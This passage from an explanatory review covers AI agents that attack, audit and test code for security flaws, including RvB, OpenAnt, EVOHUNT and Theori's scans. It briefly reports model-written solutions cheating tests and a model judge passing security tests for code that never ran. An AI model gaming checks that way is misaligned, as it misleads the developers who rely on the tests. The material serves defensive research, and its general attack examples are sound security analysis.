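Reviewers may also catch more cheats if they aren't told that the code has passed its tests. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when given this information. The strictest reviewer also rejected some genuine solutions. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

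### What carries over to security tests

The same loop could harden the tests for the invoice endpoint. The hacker would look for insecure code that passes them, such as an endpoint that protects only invoice 1042. The fixer would then add a request for invoice 1043. If the fixer also required a "not found" error, the tests would wrongly reject a solver's endpoint that redirected Alice to her own invoices, so the loop would discard the edit. None of the studies above tried this, but builders of security benchmarks have used parts of it.

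*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the security tests it inherited had the same fault as the test that a comment could satisfy. They searched the source code instead of observing the program, so adding certain comments was sometimes enough to pass. Security experts rewrote the tests to carry out real attacks. As a control, they pasted the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the result to fail the new tests.

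In *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer played a role similar to the solver's, writing another secure solution to each of the benchmark's 145 tasks before seeing the official fix. The tests accepted 143 of these solutions. The researchers also tried code that refuses every request, and had to strengthen the functional tests for six tasks before those tests rejected it.

Over-tightening can affect the code as well as the tests. In Al Mamun and Uddin's experiments, two repairs meant to block an attack on web headers rejected every header value that contained a space. The functional test missed this because it used only a value without spaces. Five other repairs made the code worse because the model-written security tests rewarded unsafe behaviour.

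Code that never runs can also pass security tests. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes two tasks in which the code did not run, but a model judge read it and marked every security test as passed. P2Patch would have recorded those results as inconclusive.

Some developers already attack their own tests before using them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, ran each new check against both the attack that prompted it and the reference solutions. Security tests have to accept more than one kind of defence, so *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* recommends checking them against several secure versions of the code and some deliberately weakened ones, but warns that even these can't rule out mistakes.

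## Attack agents on whole applications: RvB, Theori and OpenAnt

P2Patch attacks one patch at a time, but an application can be insecure even when each part looks right. Suppose the invoice endpoint now compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. The application identifies customers by a cookie that it signs with a secret key. If a coding agent left that key at the default value from a public tutorial, Alice can sign a cookie that identifies her as Bob. The ownership check then passes, and the endpoint sends her Bob's invoice. A reviewer reading only the endpoint would miss the flaw, which is in a settings file.

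Other flaws depend on facts that the code doesn't contain. A page that lists every invoice at once works well with fifty invoices but may bring down the server with a hundred thousand. Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security company Theori, said in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) that models still struggle with such flaws. Finding them requires knowing how many requests a service should handle or how large an uploaded file can get.

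### Attacking a running application

RvB, short for "Red Team vs. Blue Team", has an attacker break into a running application while a coding agent repairs it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, tested it in January on ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management system written in PHP. (The paper calls the attacker "red" and the coding agent "blue".) Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker explores the running application and tries to exploit it, in up to 30 turns. For each success, it reports the file, the faulty code, the root cause and the steps to reproduce the attack.
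2. The coding agent uses the report to find and patch the flaw, then restarts the application. It has up to three further attempts if the first repair fails.
3. RvB checks whether the attack still works and runs a regression test to see whether the service does.

The next round starts from the patched application, and the process runs for up to five rounds. Gemini 3.0 Flash plays both roles without additional training. Both agents start each round with no memory of the last one, so only the changes to the application carry over.

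Huang and colleagues describe this as a game in which the attacker gradually learns the defender's strategy π. After seeing evidence Eₖ in round k, it updates its beliefs bₖ by Bayes' rule:

bₖ₊₁(π) ∝ P(Eₖ | π) · bₖ(π)

They argue that the attacker's uncertainty, measured as entropy, can therefore never increase, but this is true only on average. If an attacker is 90% sure which of two strategies the defender uses, then sees a patch that makes both equally likely, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The experiment's results don't depend on this argument, because it doesn't measure beliefs.

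When an attack fails, the vulnerability counts as defended if the service still works and as a disruption if it doesn't. The baseline was a group of cooperating agents that had to find the flaws themselves, without an attacker. RvB overtook it in the third round, with 80% of the vulnerabilities defended, and reached 90% in the fifth. RvB never disrupted the service, while the baseline's disruption rate peaked at 60%. RvB also used 5.1 million tokens, 18% fewer than the baseline's 6.3 million, because the coding agent had less code to search.

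The difference in disruption is the most convincing result. The baseline could have stopped some attacks by deleting whole files, which an agent has little reason to do when it knows which line is faulty. But the attacker's reports gave both the location of each flaw and a working attack, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A coding agent given only the locations might have done nearly as well.

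The 90% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it represents only nine vulnerabilities in one application. The attacker had only seven distinct successful exploits in the whole contest, so unless some of those covered several vulnerabilities, at least two of the nine probably counted as defended even though the attacker had never exploited them. Huang and colleagues cite the rise from five successful exploits to seven as a sign that the attacker improved, but the count is cumulative, so it can't fall. Unlike Iranmanesh and colleagues with P2Patch, they didn't test the patches on held-out exploits, so it isn't clear how well the patches would withstand a new attacker.

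### What remains in finished applications

RvB started from flaws the researchers had chosen. In *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, Theori (2026) instead scanned 28 applications built by coding agents to see which flaws they contained. Theori sells Xint, the scanner it used, and promotes it at the end of the report, so the company has an interest in finding many serious flaws.

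Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 of the applications. The Anthropic models wrote link shorteners from a careful specification, and models from both companies wrote message boards from a casual request. The last application, Gnuboard7, was much larger. It was an AI-written reconstruction of an established PHP message-board system, meant to be more secure than the original. Xint scanned each application once, which took about 30 minutes, plus 10 for validation.

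| | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw detections | 2,160 | 6,667 | 8,827 |
| Distinct findings | 260 | 253 | 513 |
| Verified findings | 196 | 238 | 434 |
| Verified share of distinct findings | 75% | 94% | 85% |

It would be easy to divide 434 by 8,827 and conclude that only 4.9% of Xint's reports were correct. That isn't the scanner's precision, which is the share of reported flaws that are real:

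precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Precision should count each flaw once in both the numerator and the denominator. If a scanner reports Alice's access to Bob's invoice twenty times, it has found one flaw, and the other nineteen reports are duplicates rather than false alarms. Of the 8,393 detections that dropped out, 8,314 were duplicates and only 79 failed verification. The closest available estimate of precision is therefore 434 verified flaws out of 513, or 85%.

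Even that figure depends on what "verified" means, and the report is inconsistent about it. According to its methods section, proof-of-concept exploits proved that all 434 findings were exploitable. But its list of caveats describes the same findings as "not exploit-proven" and explains that they were checked against the source code, without live exploits. The report also puts the share of findings removed at about 4% in both groups, although the table implies 25% and 6%. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* (2026) repeated the stronger claim that the findings were proven exploitable. The weaker claim is safer, and it makes the 434 findings closer to a reviewer's verdicts than to counterexamples.

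The 85% figure does not measure how many flaws the scanner missed either, because Theori had no list of the flaws in each application. Theori also did not scan comparable applications written by people.

### Limits, secrets and permissions

The verified findings differed a lot between the small applications and the large one:

| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
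| Resource exhaustion | 71 | 22 | 93 |
| Missing or faulty authorization | 22 | 66 | 88 |
| Access boundaries, such as path traversal | 10 | 44 | 54 |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Cross-site scripting and similar injection | 3 | 32 | 35 |
| Weak credentials and secrets | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Other types | 47 | 56 | 103 |

Resource exhaustion was the most common type of flaw overall. Typical cases were lists with no maximum length, no limit on how often someone can send requests, and slow operations that block the whole server. Many of these flaws matter only if an attacker can first fill the application with data, so Theori treats its count of severe cases as an upper bound.

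Exposed secrets accounted for 11 of the 23 critical findings in the small applications. Many were default signing keys like the one that let Alice pose as Bob. Theori suspects that models copy these keys from quick-start examples in their training data. Functional tests don't reveal the problem because an application works the same whether its signing key is secret or publicly known.

Authorization flaws made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in Gnuboard7. In one example, someone who manages one message board can also edit a board they don't manage. Theori concludes that permission checks work in small applications but fail as applications grow.

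The percentages alone are a poor argument for this. Authorization rises from 18% to 31% of findings even when resource exhaustion is left out, so its share didn't rise only because resource exhaustion was less prominent in the large application. But there was only one large application, and it differed from the others in more than size. It also had many more places where a check could be missing. To show that agents become more careless as applications grow, Theori would need the share of endpoints with a missing check, which it doesn't report. Even if that share stays constant, a larger application will contain more such flaws.

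Injection flaws, in which an attacker's input runs as code or commands, were rare in the small applications but made up 41 of the 238 findings (17%) in Gnuboard7, where they included cross-site scripting and command injection. Theori's report that injection flaws barely appeared is therefore true only of the small applications.

### An attacker with only a browser

Someone still has to decide which of a scanner's findings a real attacker could use. Knostic's *Introducing OpenAnt* (2026) warns that a model asked to judge this by acting as the attacker "will say yes to almost anything". It tends to invent attacks that would be pointless because they assume the attacker already has an administrator's password or access to the server.

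Knostic, a company that secures coding agents, developed OpenAnt to avoid this. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe how it works in six stages:

1. A parser extracts every function in a project and records which functions call which.
2. A filter keeps only the functions that outside input can reach.
3. A model explores the surrounding code and decides which of those functions are really exposed to an attacker.
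4. A second model looks for vulnerabilities in the exposed functions.
5. That model then plays an attacker who has only a browser, with no administrator's password and no access to the server or its files. It must try several approaches and trace each one step by step through the code.
6. A model writes an exploit and a test environment for each surviving finding, and OpenAnt runs them in a container.

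The fifth stage, which the paper calls adversarial verification, also requires that an attack harm someone other than the attacker. For example, OpenAnt drops a finding if Alice can only make a message appear on her own invoice, but keeps it if she can make the message appear on Bob's. The attacking agent in this stage only reads code, so it resembles a reviewer with strict instructions. No exploit runs until the sixth stage.

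Korda and Evron tested OpenAnt on eight open-source projects. The table also shows two of them separately: OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Flowise, a platform for building AI workflows.

| Remaining after each stage | All eight projects | OpenSSL | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 | 15,232 | 3,564 |
| Reachable from outside | 2,281 | 390 | 303 |
| Exposed to an attacker | 586 | 49 | 160 |
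| Flagged as vulnerable | 376 | 28 | 129 |
| Confirmed by the simulated attacker | 190 | 3 | 85 |
| Reproduced in a container | 144 | 1 | 64 |

The simulated attacker rejected about half of the flagged findings overall, but 25 of 28 in OpenSSL and only 44 of 129 in Flowise. The difference makes sense because OpenSSL has had years of scrutiny and Flowise lets users run their own workflows. Flowise and a similar platform, n8n, account for 147 of the 190 confirmed findings, so the totals mostly reflect two projects.

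Missing authorization was the largest category, with 29 confirmed findings, which is consistent with Theori's results for Gnuboard7. Resource exhaustion, the most common flaw in Theori's study, accounted for six. Korda and Evron designed OpenAnt to follow dangerous input through a program, and they explicitly exclude flaws caused by a missing limit or by complicated interactions between components. A low count from OpenAnt is therefore not evidence that such flaws are rare.

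OpenAnt could also miss flaws because of its early filter, which discards 96% of functions before any model reads them. The filter relies on patterns such as the line that connects the invoice function to a web address. If a project receives input in an unusual way, the filter may discard everything behind that entry point. But the evaluation cost only $1,461, or about $10 per reproduced finding, and Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the filter.

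### How far to trust the reproduced findings

OpenAnt reproduced 144 of the 190 confirmed findings, or 76%. Of the tests for the other 46, 24 were inconclusive and eight failed with errors, which neither confirms nor refutes those findings. Race conditions, for example, are hard to trigger on demand because they depend on the exact order of events.

Korda and Evron treat 76% as a lower bound on the simulated attacker's accuracy, which would be right if every successful test had attacked the real flaw. But the same model writes the attack, builds the environment and writes the code that reports the result, the kind of arrangement FALCON was designed to avoid. If OpenAnt's tests were as unreliable as the exploits in *PoC-Gym*, where 56% of apparent successes were real, about 81 of its 144 successful tests would be sound. This is only an illustration, because the tasks and models differ, but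 Knostic itself acknowledges that a questionably designed test can technically confirm a flaw, especially in C projects.

Consultants at Mandiant, Google's security firm, try to reproduce the exploit for every finding that the company's own discovery agents confirm, and discard any they can't reproduce, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities in just two days* (2026).

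### How much the attackers miss

Neither Theori nor Knostic measured how many flaws their systems missed. That requires projects with known flaws and agents that don't know what those flaws are. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a system called EVOHUNT in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. They collected 371 serious vulnerabilities published between January and April 2026, gave agents the affected projects, and counted how often the agents found the published flaw. The agents received no description of the flaw, unlike PRPO's reviewer when it searched whole projects.

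EVOHUNT improves an agent by rewriting its instructions, or "playbook", without changing the model. The playbook starts empty. An agent uses it to audit projects with known flaws from 2023 to 2025, an evaluator compares the results with the published answers, and a third agent revises the playbook to address the mistakes. EVOHUNT then tests the old and new versions on the same batch of projects and keeps the better one. Finding the flaw has a weight of 0.7 in the score, and reproducing it has a weight of 0.3.

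After about a month and $1,400 in subscriptions, the researchers froze the two playbooks, one written by GPT-5.4 and one by the open model GLM 5.1. They compared agents using these playbooks with Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanning product.

| Agent | Published flaws found, of 371 | Found with a full working exploit | False alarms in a sample of other serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
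| Codex Security | 34 (9.2%) | 13 | not measured |
| GPT-5.4, empty playbook | 6 (1.6%) | 4 | 5 of 17 |
| GPT-5.4, evolved playbook | 23 (6.2%) | 23 | 0 of 25 |
| GLM 5.1, empty playbook | 36 (9.7%) | 18 | 12 of 27 |
| GLM 5.1, evolved playbook | 42 (11.3%) | 31 | 13 of 29 |

The best agent missed 329 of the 371 flaws. All 371 were serious, and the researchers had selected flaws that an outsider could exploit without unusual conditions and that an agent could reproduce on a local machine. If this agent reports no such flaws in a project, that is very weak evidence that the project is safe. Newer models might find more, and so might longer audits, since each EVOHUNT audit stopped after two hours at most.

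The agents also found real flaws other than the published one, which this score counts as misses. In one case, an agent missed its target but found a different flaw in the same project that later received its own advisory. GLM 5.1 with its evolved playbook reported 370 other serious findings, of which roughly 200 were real if the sample of 29 is representative. These discoveries make the audits more useful than the 11.3% figure reflects, but agents still overlook a particular known flaw just as often. Project maintainers had confirmed 28 new vulnerabilities by the time the paper appeared and have confirmed six more since, according to Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI's Codex Security* (2026).

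"Outperformed" in that headline is too strong, because the difference between 42 and 34 flaws could easily be chance, and the two systems used different models and software. GLM found only six more flaws with its playbook, which could also be chance, but GPT-5.4's rise from six to 23 almost certainly wasn't. A language model did the scoring, so some borderline matches may be wrong.

The two playbooks developed opposite styles. GPT-5.4's limits the agent to a few parts of the application at a time and requires a working exploit before the agent reports anything. GLM's contains more than thirty instructions to list everything or keep looking, and allows weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues also gave the playbooks to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a short supplement adapted to that model. It found 9 flaws with an empty playbook, 19 with GPT-5.4's and 24 with GLM's, so the smaller model benefited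 more from instructions to search everywhere. But with GLM's playbook it also produced about four times as many other serious findings for someone to check, 194 compared with 48.

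## Comparing the detection rates

The reported detection rates can't be used to rank the systems, because each divides a different count by a different total. Le and colleagues report 98.7% for FALCON's judge, Pahwa and colleagues report 64.8% for PRPO's reviewer, and Iranmanesh and colleagues report 41% for P2Patch's attacker. The best EVOHUNT agent reached 11.3%. Huang and colleagues report 90% for RvB, Korda and Evron report 76% for OpenAnt, and *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports 85%.

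| Figure | Counted | Out of | Whose code | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.7%, FALCON's judge | Correct verdicts on finished runs | Runs of CWEval's own test inputs | Short programs by three GPT models | CWEval's labels |
| 64.8%, PRPO's reviewer | Correct verdicts, averaged over vulnerable and clean patches | Patches to four applications absent from training | Model-written patches to open-source applications | Prepared exploits |
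| 41%, P2Patch's attacker | Runs with at least one new exploit | 101 repair runs | Java and C/C++ projects patched by Claude Haiku 4.5 | A run of the exploit in a container |
| 11.3%, best EVOHUNT agent | Published flaws that the agent found | 371 serious flaws from early 2026 | Public software projects | A model that compared reports with the published flaws |
| 90%, RvB | Flaws defended with the service still working | 10 known flaws | One PHP application patched by Gemini 3.0 Flash | A repeated attack and a regression test |
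| 85%, Theori's scanner | Findings that passed verification | 513 distinct findings | 28 applications by coding agents | A check against the source code |
| 76%, OpenAnt | Findings reproduced by a running exploit | 190 findings | Eight open-source projects | A test by the model that wrote the exploit |

The rates also have different baselines. Guessing would score about 50% on the tests of FALCON's judge and PRPO's reviewer, while an EVOHUNT agent that reported nothing would score 0%. P2Patch's rate has no ideal value because perfect patches would reduce it to 0% however good the attacker was. The 85% and 76% figures cover only flaws that a scanner reported, so flaws the scanner missed can't lower them.

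### Reaching the flaw and recognising it

Suppose a program contains one flaw. A system that relies on attacks detects it only if an attack reaches the flaw and the judge then recognises the violation:

P(detect) = P(reach) × P(recognise | reach)

If the attacker reaches the flaw in 30% of searches and the judge recognises 98% of the violations it sees, the system detects the flaw in 0.30 × 0.98 = 29.4% of searches. A perfect judge would raise this only to 30%, while an attacker that reached the flaw twice as often would raise it to 58.8%.

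FALCON's 98.7% measures only how well its judge recognizes dangerous runs, because the test used CWEval's inputs rather than FALCON's own attacks. EVOHUNT's 11.3% is the combined rate for producing a dangerous run and recognizing it. PRPO's reviewer has to predict the dangerous run and judge it in a single reading, so its score doesn't separate the two steps.

Agents now seem to be worse at reaching flaws than at recognising them. This is an inference across benchmarks that differ in code, models and types of flaw, so it could be wrong for any particular system. FALCON's full judge recognised up to 99.8% of violations. Even if EVOHUNT's agents recognised only 72% of the flaws they reached, which was GPT-5.2's rate when reading source code in the tests of FALCON's judge, they would have reached only about 16% of the published flaws (0.113 / 0.72).

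P2Patch's results support the same conclusion within a single study. Of its 98 accepted patches, 76 blocked every held-out exploit that the official fix blocks, and the other 22 failed to block at least one. Only four runs ended because they reached the round limit, so in at least 18 of these 22 cases the attacker's last search failed although a working exploit existed. The program that checked the attacker's exploits also ran the held-out ones and recorded them as successful, so these failures came from the search.

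How much an attacker can exploit also depends on the access it starts with. *MobileCybench* (K., 2026) had five coding agents attack 13 Android applications and replayed their exploits against 495 executable checks, each tied to one security property. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, triggered a check in 53.8% of the applications when it could install a malicious app on the victim's phone. When it was a remote attacker with an ordinary account, the rate was 16.7%. Both settings used the same method of judging, but some of the applications may have had no flaw that a remote attacker could use, so the lower figure isn't purely a measure of the agent's skill.

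Better-organised searches can find many more flaws. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) looked for memory-safety flaws by having cheap models read every source file several times, each time with a different question. A stronger model then tried to confirm the most promising suspected flaws by writing inputs that trigger a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. On 100 projects and at similar cost, Revelio found 175 flaws, while three general coding agents found 55, 39 and 31. The general agents used stronger models, so Revelio's advantage probably came from the way it searched. Hou and colleagues think Revelio can find most memory-safety flaws, which would make these flaws an exception to the inference above.

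Knowing the flaw in advance makes an even bigger difference. AuraForge's tests, which start from a public vulnerability record, caught 98.6% of the solutions labeled vulnerable in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. That rate is probably somewhat too high, but the contrast with 11.3% suggests that finding an unknown flaw is harder for attackers than demonstrating a known one.

Recognition could still become the weaker factor when the rule being broken isn't written down. CWEval's flaws belong to 31 known types, and many leave obvious signs in the execution trace. But if the invoice endpoint sends Alice a PDF of Bob's invoice, the trace looks harmless unless the judge knows that the invoice is Bob's and that invoices are private.

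### How many alerts are real

A detection rate doesn't tell a developer how many alerts will turn out to be real. That also depends on how common vulnerable changes are. If b is the share of changes that are vulnerable, the share of alerts that are real is

b · TPR / (b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR)

PRPO's reviewer can catch 84% of vulnerable patches in the application it trained on, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. If it reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 (5%) are vulnerable, it flags 42 of the vulnerable changes and 95 of the 950 clean ones, so only 42 of its 137 alerts (30.7%) are real. If just 10 of the 1,000 changes are vulnerable, it catches 8.4 of them on average and raises 99 false alarms, so 7.8% of its alerts are real. A developer would then have to investigate about 13 alerts to find each flaw.

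Pahwa and colleagues present both results as a warning, because their test sets contained equal numbers of vulnerable and clean patches. The figures are worse on unseen applications, where the reviewer caught 53% of flaws at the same false-positive rate. At those rates, 21.8% of alerts would be real if 5% of changes were vulnerable, and 5.1% if 1% were.

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

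odds that an alert is real = (b / (1 − b)) × (TPR / FPR)

If a reviewer flags 84% of vulnerable changes and 10% of safe ones, an alert multiplies the odds that a change is vulnerable by 8.4. When 1% of changes are vulnerable, those odds start at 1 to 99, so the multiplier must be 99 for half the alerts to be real. A reviewer that catches 84% of vulnerable changes would therefore need a false-positive rate of about 0.85%. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few vulnerable changes.

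One way to reduce false alarms is to act on an alert only if an attacker can produce a working exploit. This illustration assumes that the attacker succeeds on 76% of the real alerts, which is OpenAnt's reproduction rate, and that the judge wrongly accepts an exploit for 2.7% of the false ones, which is the false-positive rate of FALCON's full judge. These numbers come from different systems, and OpenAnt's 190 findings probably included some false alarms, so the result is only a rough estimate of the effect.

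| Procedure | Real alerts, 5% of changes vulnerable | Real alerts, 1% of changes vulnerable | Vulnerable changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 30.7% | 7.8% | 16% |
| Reviewer, then one exploit attempt | 92.6% | 70.5% | 36% |
| Reviewer, then ten attempts, with the same 76% success | 58.4% | 21.2% | 36% |

If the procedure requires an exploit, most of its alerts are real, but it misses more than twice as many flaws. In the example with 50 vulnerable changes, the reviewer alone misses eight, and the exploit requirement discards about ten more.

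The last row shows that each additional attack adds another chance of a false alarm, because FALCON calls a program insecure if even one trace contains a violation. If the judge wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless traces and its errors are independent, ten harmless traces will produce at least one false alarm 24% of the time (1 − 0.973¹⁰). Real errors probably cluster on the same programs, which would lower this figure, but even an accurate judge can produce many false alarms over many runs. Hou and colleagues avoid this problem because their sanitizer produced no false positives, but a sanitizer can't detect violations such as Alice receiving Bob's invoice.

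Requiring a working exploit also excludes some types of flaw more often than others. OpenAnt reproduced 16 of 18 findings about path traversal and similar file access, but only 10 of 17 about cross-site scripting and similar injection, and 2 of 6 about resource exhaustion. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because access to a file outside the permitted folder is easy to demonstrate, while exhausting a server may require more data or time than a small test container allows. Resource exhaustion was the most common type of flaw in Theori's scans, so a team that discarded every unproven alert could lose many findings of that type. It seems better to fix proven flaws first and keep the unproven ones in a separate list for a person to review.

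### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance of a flaw, by an amount that depends on how good the attacker is. Let b now be the chance that a particular flaw exists and d the chance that the attacker would find it. If the attacker finds nothing, the chance falls to

b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

If code has a 20% chance of being vulnerable, a failed search by an attacker with a detection rate of d = 84% lowers that chance to 3.8%. At EVOHUNT's best detection rate, 11.3%, a failed search lowers it to 18.2%. A failed search at the lower rate is therefore very weak evidence that the code is secure, even if it took two hours and produced a long report.

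P2Patch allows a rough check against real code. About 94 of its accepted patches survived the attacker's last search, and at least 18 of those, or roughly one in five, have a known gap. The true share is probably higher, because the held-out exploits don't cover every attack and the count leaves out the gaps in the official fixes.

Repeated failures are better evidence, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much better. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

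(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small, and the resulting limit of 3/n is called the rule of three. After 100 failures, the attacker's success rate is probably below about 3%. After ten failures, the rule gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%, so an attacker that succeeds in one try out of four could still produce ten failed scripts. P2Patch stops after its first failed search. The approximation doesn't work for n = 1, and the exact limit is 95%, so one failed search rules out very few success rates.

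Even a low limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. The probability p depends on the model, its instructions, its tools and the version of the program it attacked. For example, FALCON's attacker is not allowed to rely on timing, so it has practically no chance of demonstrating the Django password flaw. Ten thousand failed scripts would give an upper limit on p of 3 in 10,000. That limit would be correct for that attacker, but a person who timed the responses might find the flaw within an afternoon.

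### Shared blind spots

The rule of three also requires independent tries. FALCON has its attacker generate five to ten scripts at once, and if the model gets the application's login handling wrong, all the scripts may fail for that one reason. Using several models helps less if they have similar gaps.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a flaw belongs to a type that every available model overlooks. Otherwise, each try finds it 30% of the time. The average success rate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, so someone who assumed independence would expect ten tries to miss the flaw 0.79¹⁰ = 9% of the time. The real figure is

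0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7¹⁰ = 32%

More tries can never bring it below 30%. Only a different kind of attacker can.

There is some evidence that attempts by similar models tend to earn similar rewards. The rewards of two PRPO attackers on the same task had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.78 for two attempts by the same attacker. Both correlations partly reflect the task's difficulty, but the difference suggests that even a slightly different attacker adds some variety.

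There is less evidence on writers and reviewers. Pahwa and colleagues state, but don't measure, that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family make correlated errors, so the reviewer is least able to catch the weaknesses the writer introduces. Models can share a blind spot when writing code, as they did on CWEval's log-injection tasks. But Sun and colleagues' agents usually recognised flaws in their own code when asked, and all four models in P2Patch's comparison often broke their own patches.

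These results don't show whether a different model would find more vulnerabilities, because each model examined only its own code. A better experiment would have each model attack every model's patches, including its own. If models did worse on their own code than their results on other models' code predicted, this would be good evidence for using different model families to write and attack. Until someone runs this experiment, mixing families is a reasonable precaution, but its benefit is unknown.

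### Livshits's objection

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that this approach has a basic limit. It describes the approach as a triangle of generator, checker and attacker, and calls using AI to secure AI-written code "fighting fire with fire".

Livshits argues that valuable exploits often depend on a long chain of unusual conditions, such as an error-handling branch, a malformed file or two requests that arrive at almost the same moment. Large programs have too many possible executions to try them all. The defender's attacking agent has a fixed budget of time and computation, so it must miss many of the rare paths. It must also avoid damaging the systems it tests. A real adversary can concentrate on one target for as long as it likes and learn from every crash or delay. Livshits therefore concludes that a search that finds no flaw has often just not reached one.

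Code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's, and an adversary may already have a better private model than any the defender can use. Livshits calls this a lack of forward security.

In FALCON's attack experiment, GPT-5.4 at the largest budget broke at least 28 programs that the small model gpt-oss-20b had failed to break, although some of these successes may have been false alarms.

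Public vulnerability records suggest that something similar is happening to existing software. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organizations published in June 2026. That is more than three times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. In July the count was about 2,500, or five times the old record. The count would also rise if people searched more, so it doesn't directly measure the strength of attackers. But the increase is large enough that code that passed an audit in 2025 is worth auditing again.

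One reply to Livshits is that a path that is rare in normal use isn't necessarily hard to find. Almost no ordinary archive contains an entry like `../target_EVIL/f`, but anyone who reads the faulty check in plexus-utils and notices that it compares characters can write that entry immediately. A language model can read the check too, so it doesn't have to find the input by chance. Revelio found 19 previously unknown flaws in seven projects that had undergone continuous fuzzing for five to eight years, at a total cost of about $300. This is good evidence that a directed search can reach paths that years of random testing missed. It also supports Livshits's point about time, because a new method found flaws in code that had survived years of testing.

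Defenders can also use later models. If a company repeats its attacks with each new model, its code won't face next year's attackers after being tested only with this year's models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both started programs that use their strongest models to find flaws before criminals do. But repeated testing helps only if somebody still maintains the software and its users install the updates. It also doesn't help much during the months when an adversary has the better model.

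Defenders have the source code and many adversaries don't, but K.'s results suggest that this advantage is smaller than one might expect. Across all agents and both attack positions, access to the source code raised the share of applications with a triggered check from 28.8% to 32.8%. The agents without it still had the obfuscated application file, so the advantage could be larger for a web service whose code never leaves the server.

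When P2Patch's attacker finds an exploit and the coding agent properly closes the gap, no later adversary can use it, including those with better models. Livshits also writes that deploying an automated attacker merely changes which part of the vulnerability space someone explores, which undersells the approach. The argument is much stronger against the claim that code is secure because an attacker found nothing. To support that claim, a defender would need a method that covers the executions no attacker tried.

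### Constrained generation

Livshits prefers to prevent insecure code while the model is writing it. In constrained decoding, a program checks the model's output during generation and blocks continuations that would break a fixed rule. The rule might require a bounds check before every array access, or a function that neutralises dangerous characters before any text goes into a web page. If the rule is correct and the model can't bypass it, that type of flaw can't occur, even on code paths that rarely run.

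Softer methods, such as prefix tuning, steer the model without forcing it. Prefix tuning adds a learned prefix that influences everything the model writes afterwards. According to Livshits, it raised the share of secure programs from the small model CodeGen-2.7B from 59% to 92%. That left 8% insecure, and later work found that the method can make code less likely to work. Livshits therefore wants hard rules that don't depend on probabilities.

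Hard rules are difficult to apply to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. If a half-written function has read a user's input but not yet cleaned it, a checker can't tell whether the cleaning will come later. Diffusion models produce a whole draft and refine it repeatedly, so the checker could examine the complete program at each step. Livshits considers them especially promising for this reason but gives no measurements to support this.

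The argument also relies on the observation that most security fixes are small and local, often one or two lines within a single function. The invoice endpoint's repair does take only two lines, but they are easy to insert only for someone who knows that invoices have owners and that only their owners may download them. The people who run the business have to supply that rule, unlike a general rule about array bounds, which works in every program.

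A rule can also be too weak. The 2016 fix in plexus-utils was short, local and in the right place, and it would have satisfied a constraint that only required some path check. Constraints are safer if they insert a single, carefully reviewed function instead of letting the model write its own. They are likely to work best for weaknesses that look the same everywhere, such as buffer overflows, cross-site scripting and path traversal. They are poorly suited to missing authorization, the largest category among OpenAnt's findings.

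### Formal verification

The goal of formal verification is to prove that an invariant holds in every execution, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Verification requires a precise specification and a mathematical model of the program's behavior.

Livshits describes a recent system of this kind, Astrogator. The user states a request in a formal language meant to be readable enough for the user to check. Astrogator translates both the request and the generated code into a simplified model of changes to a computer, such as new files and installed packages, and compares the two. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

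The base-rate calculation for a reviewer's alerts also applies to these rates. Suppose half of all generated programs are incorrect and, in the worst case, every incorrect program that Astrogator fails to identify passes as correct. Then 0.5 × 0.08 = 4% of all programs are incorrect but pass, and 0.5 × 0.83 = 41.5% are correct and pass, so about 9% of the programs that pass are incorrect. That is good for a filter but far from the certainty that the word "verification" suggests. For the 17% of correct programs that don't pass, someone also has to decide whether the program or the proof attempt is at fault.

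Another system, ARC, uses language models to turn written policies into logic and then checks whether statements follow from them. For important decisions, it repeats the translation several times and compares the results. Livshits reports soundness above 99%, meaning ARC almost never accepts a statement that doesn't follow. However, ARC checks statements in ordinary language, so this figure doesn't show how well a similar method would work on a large program.

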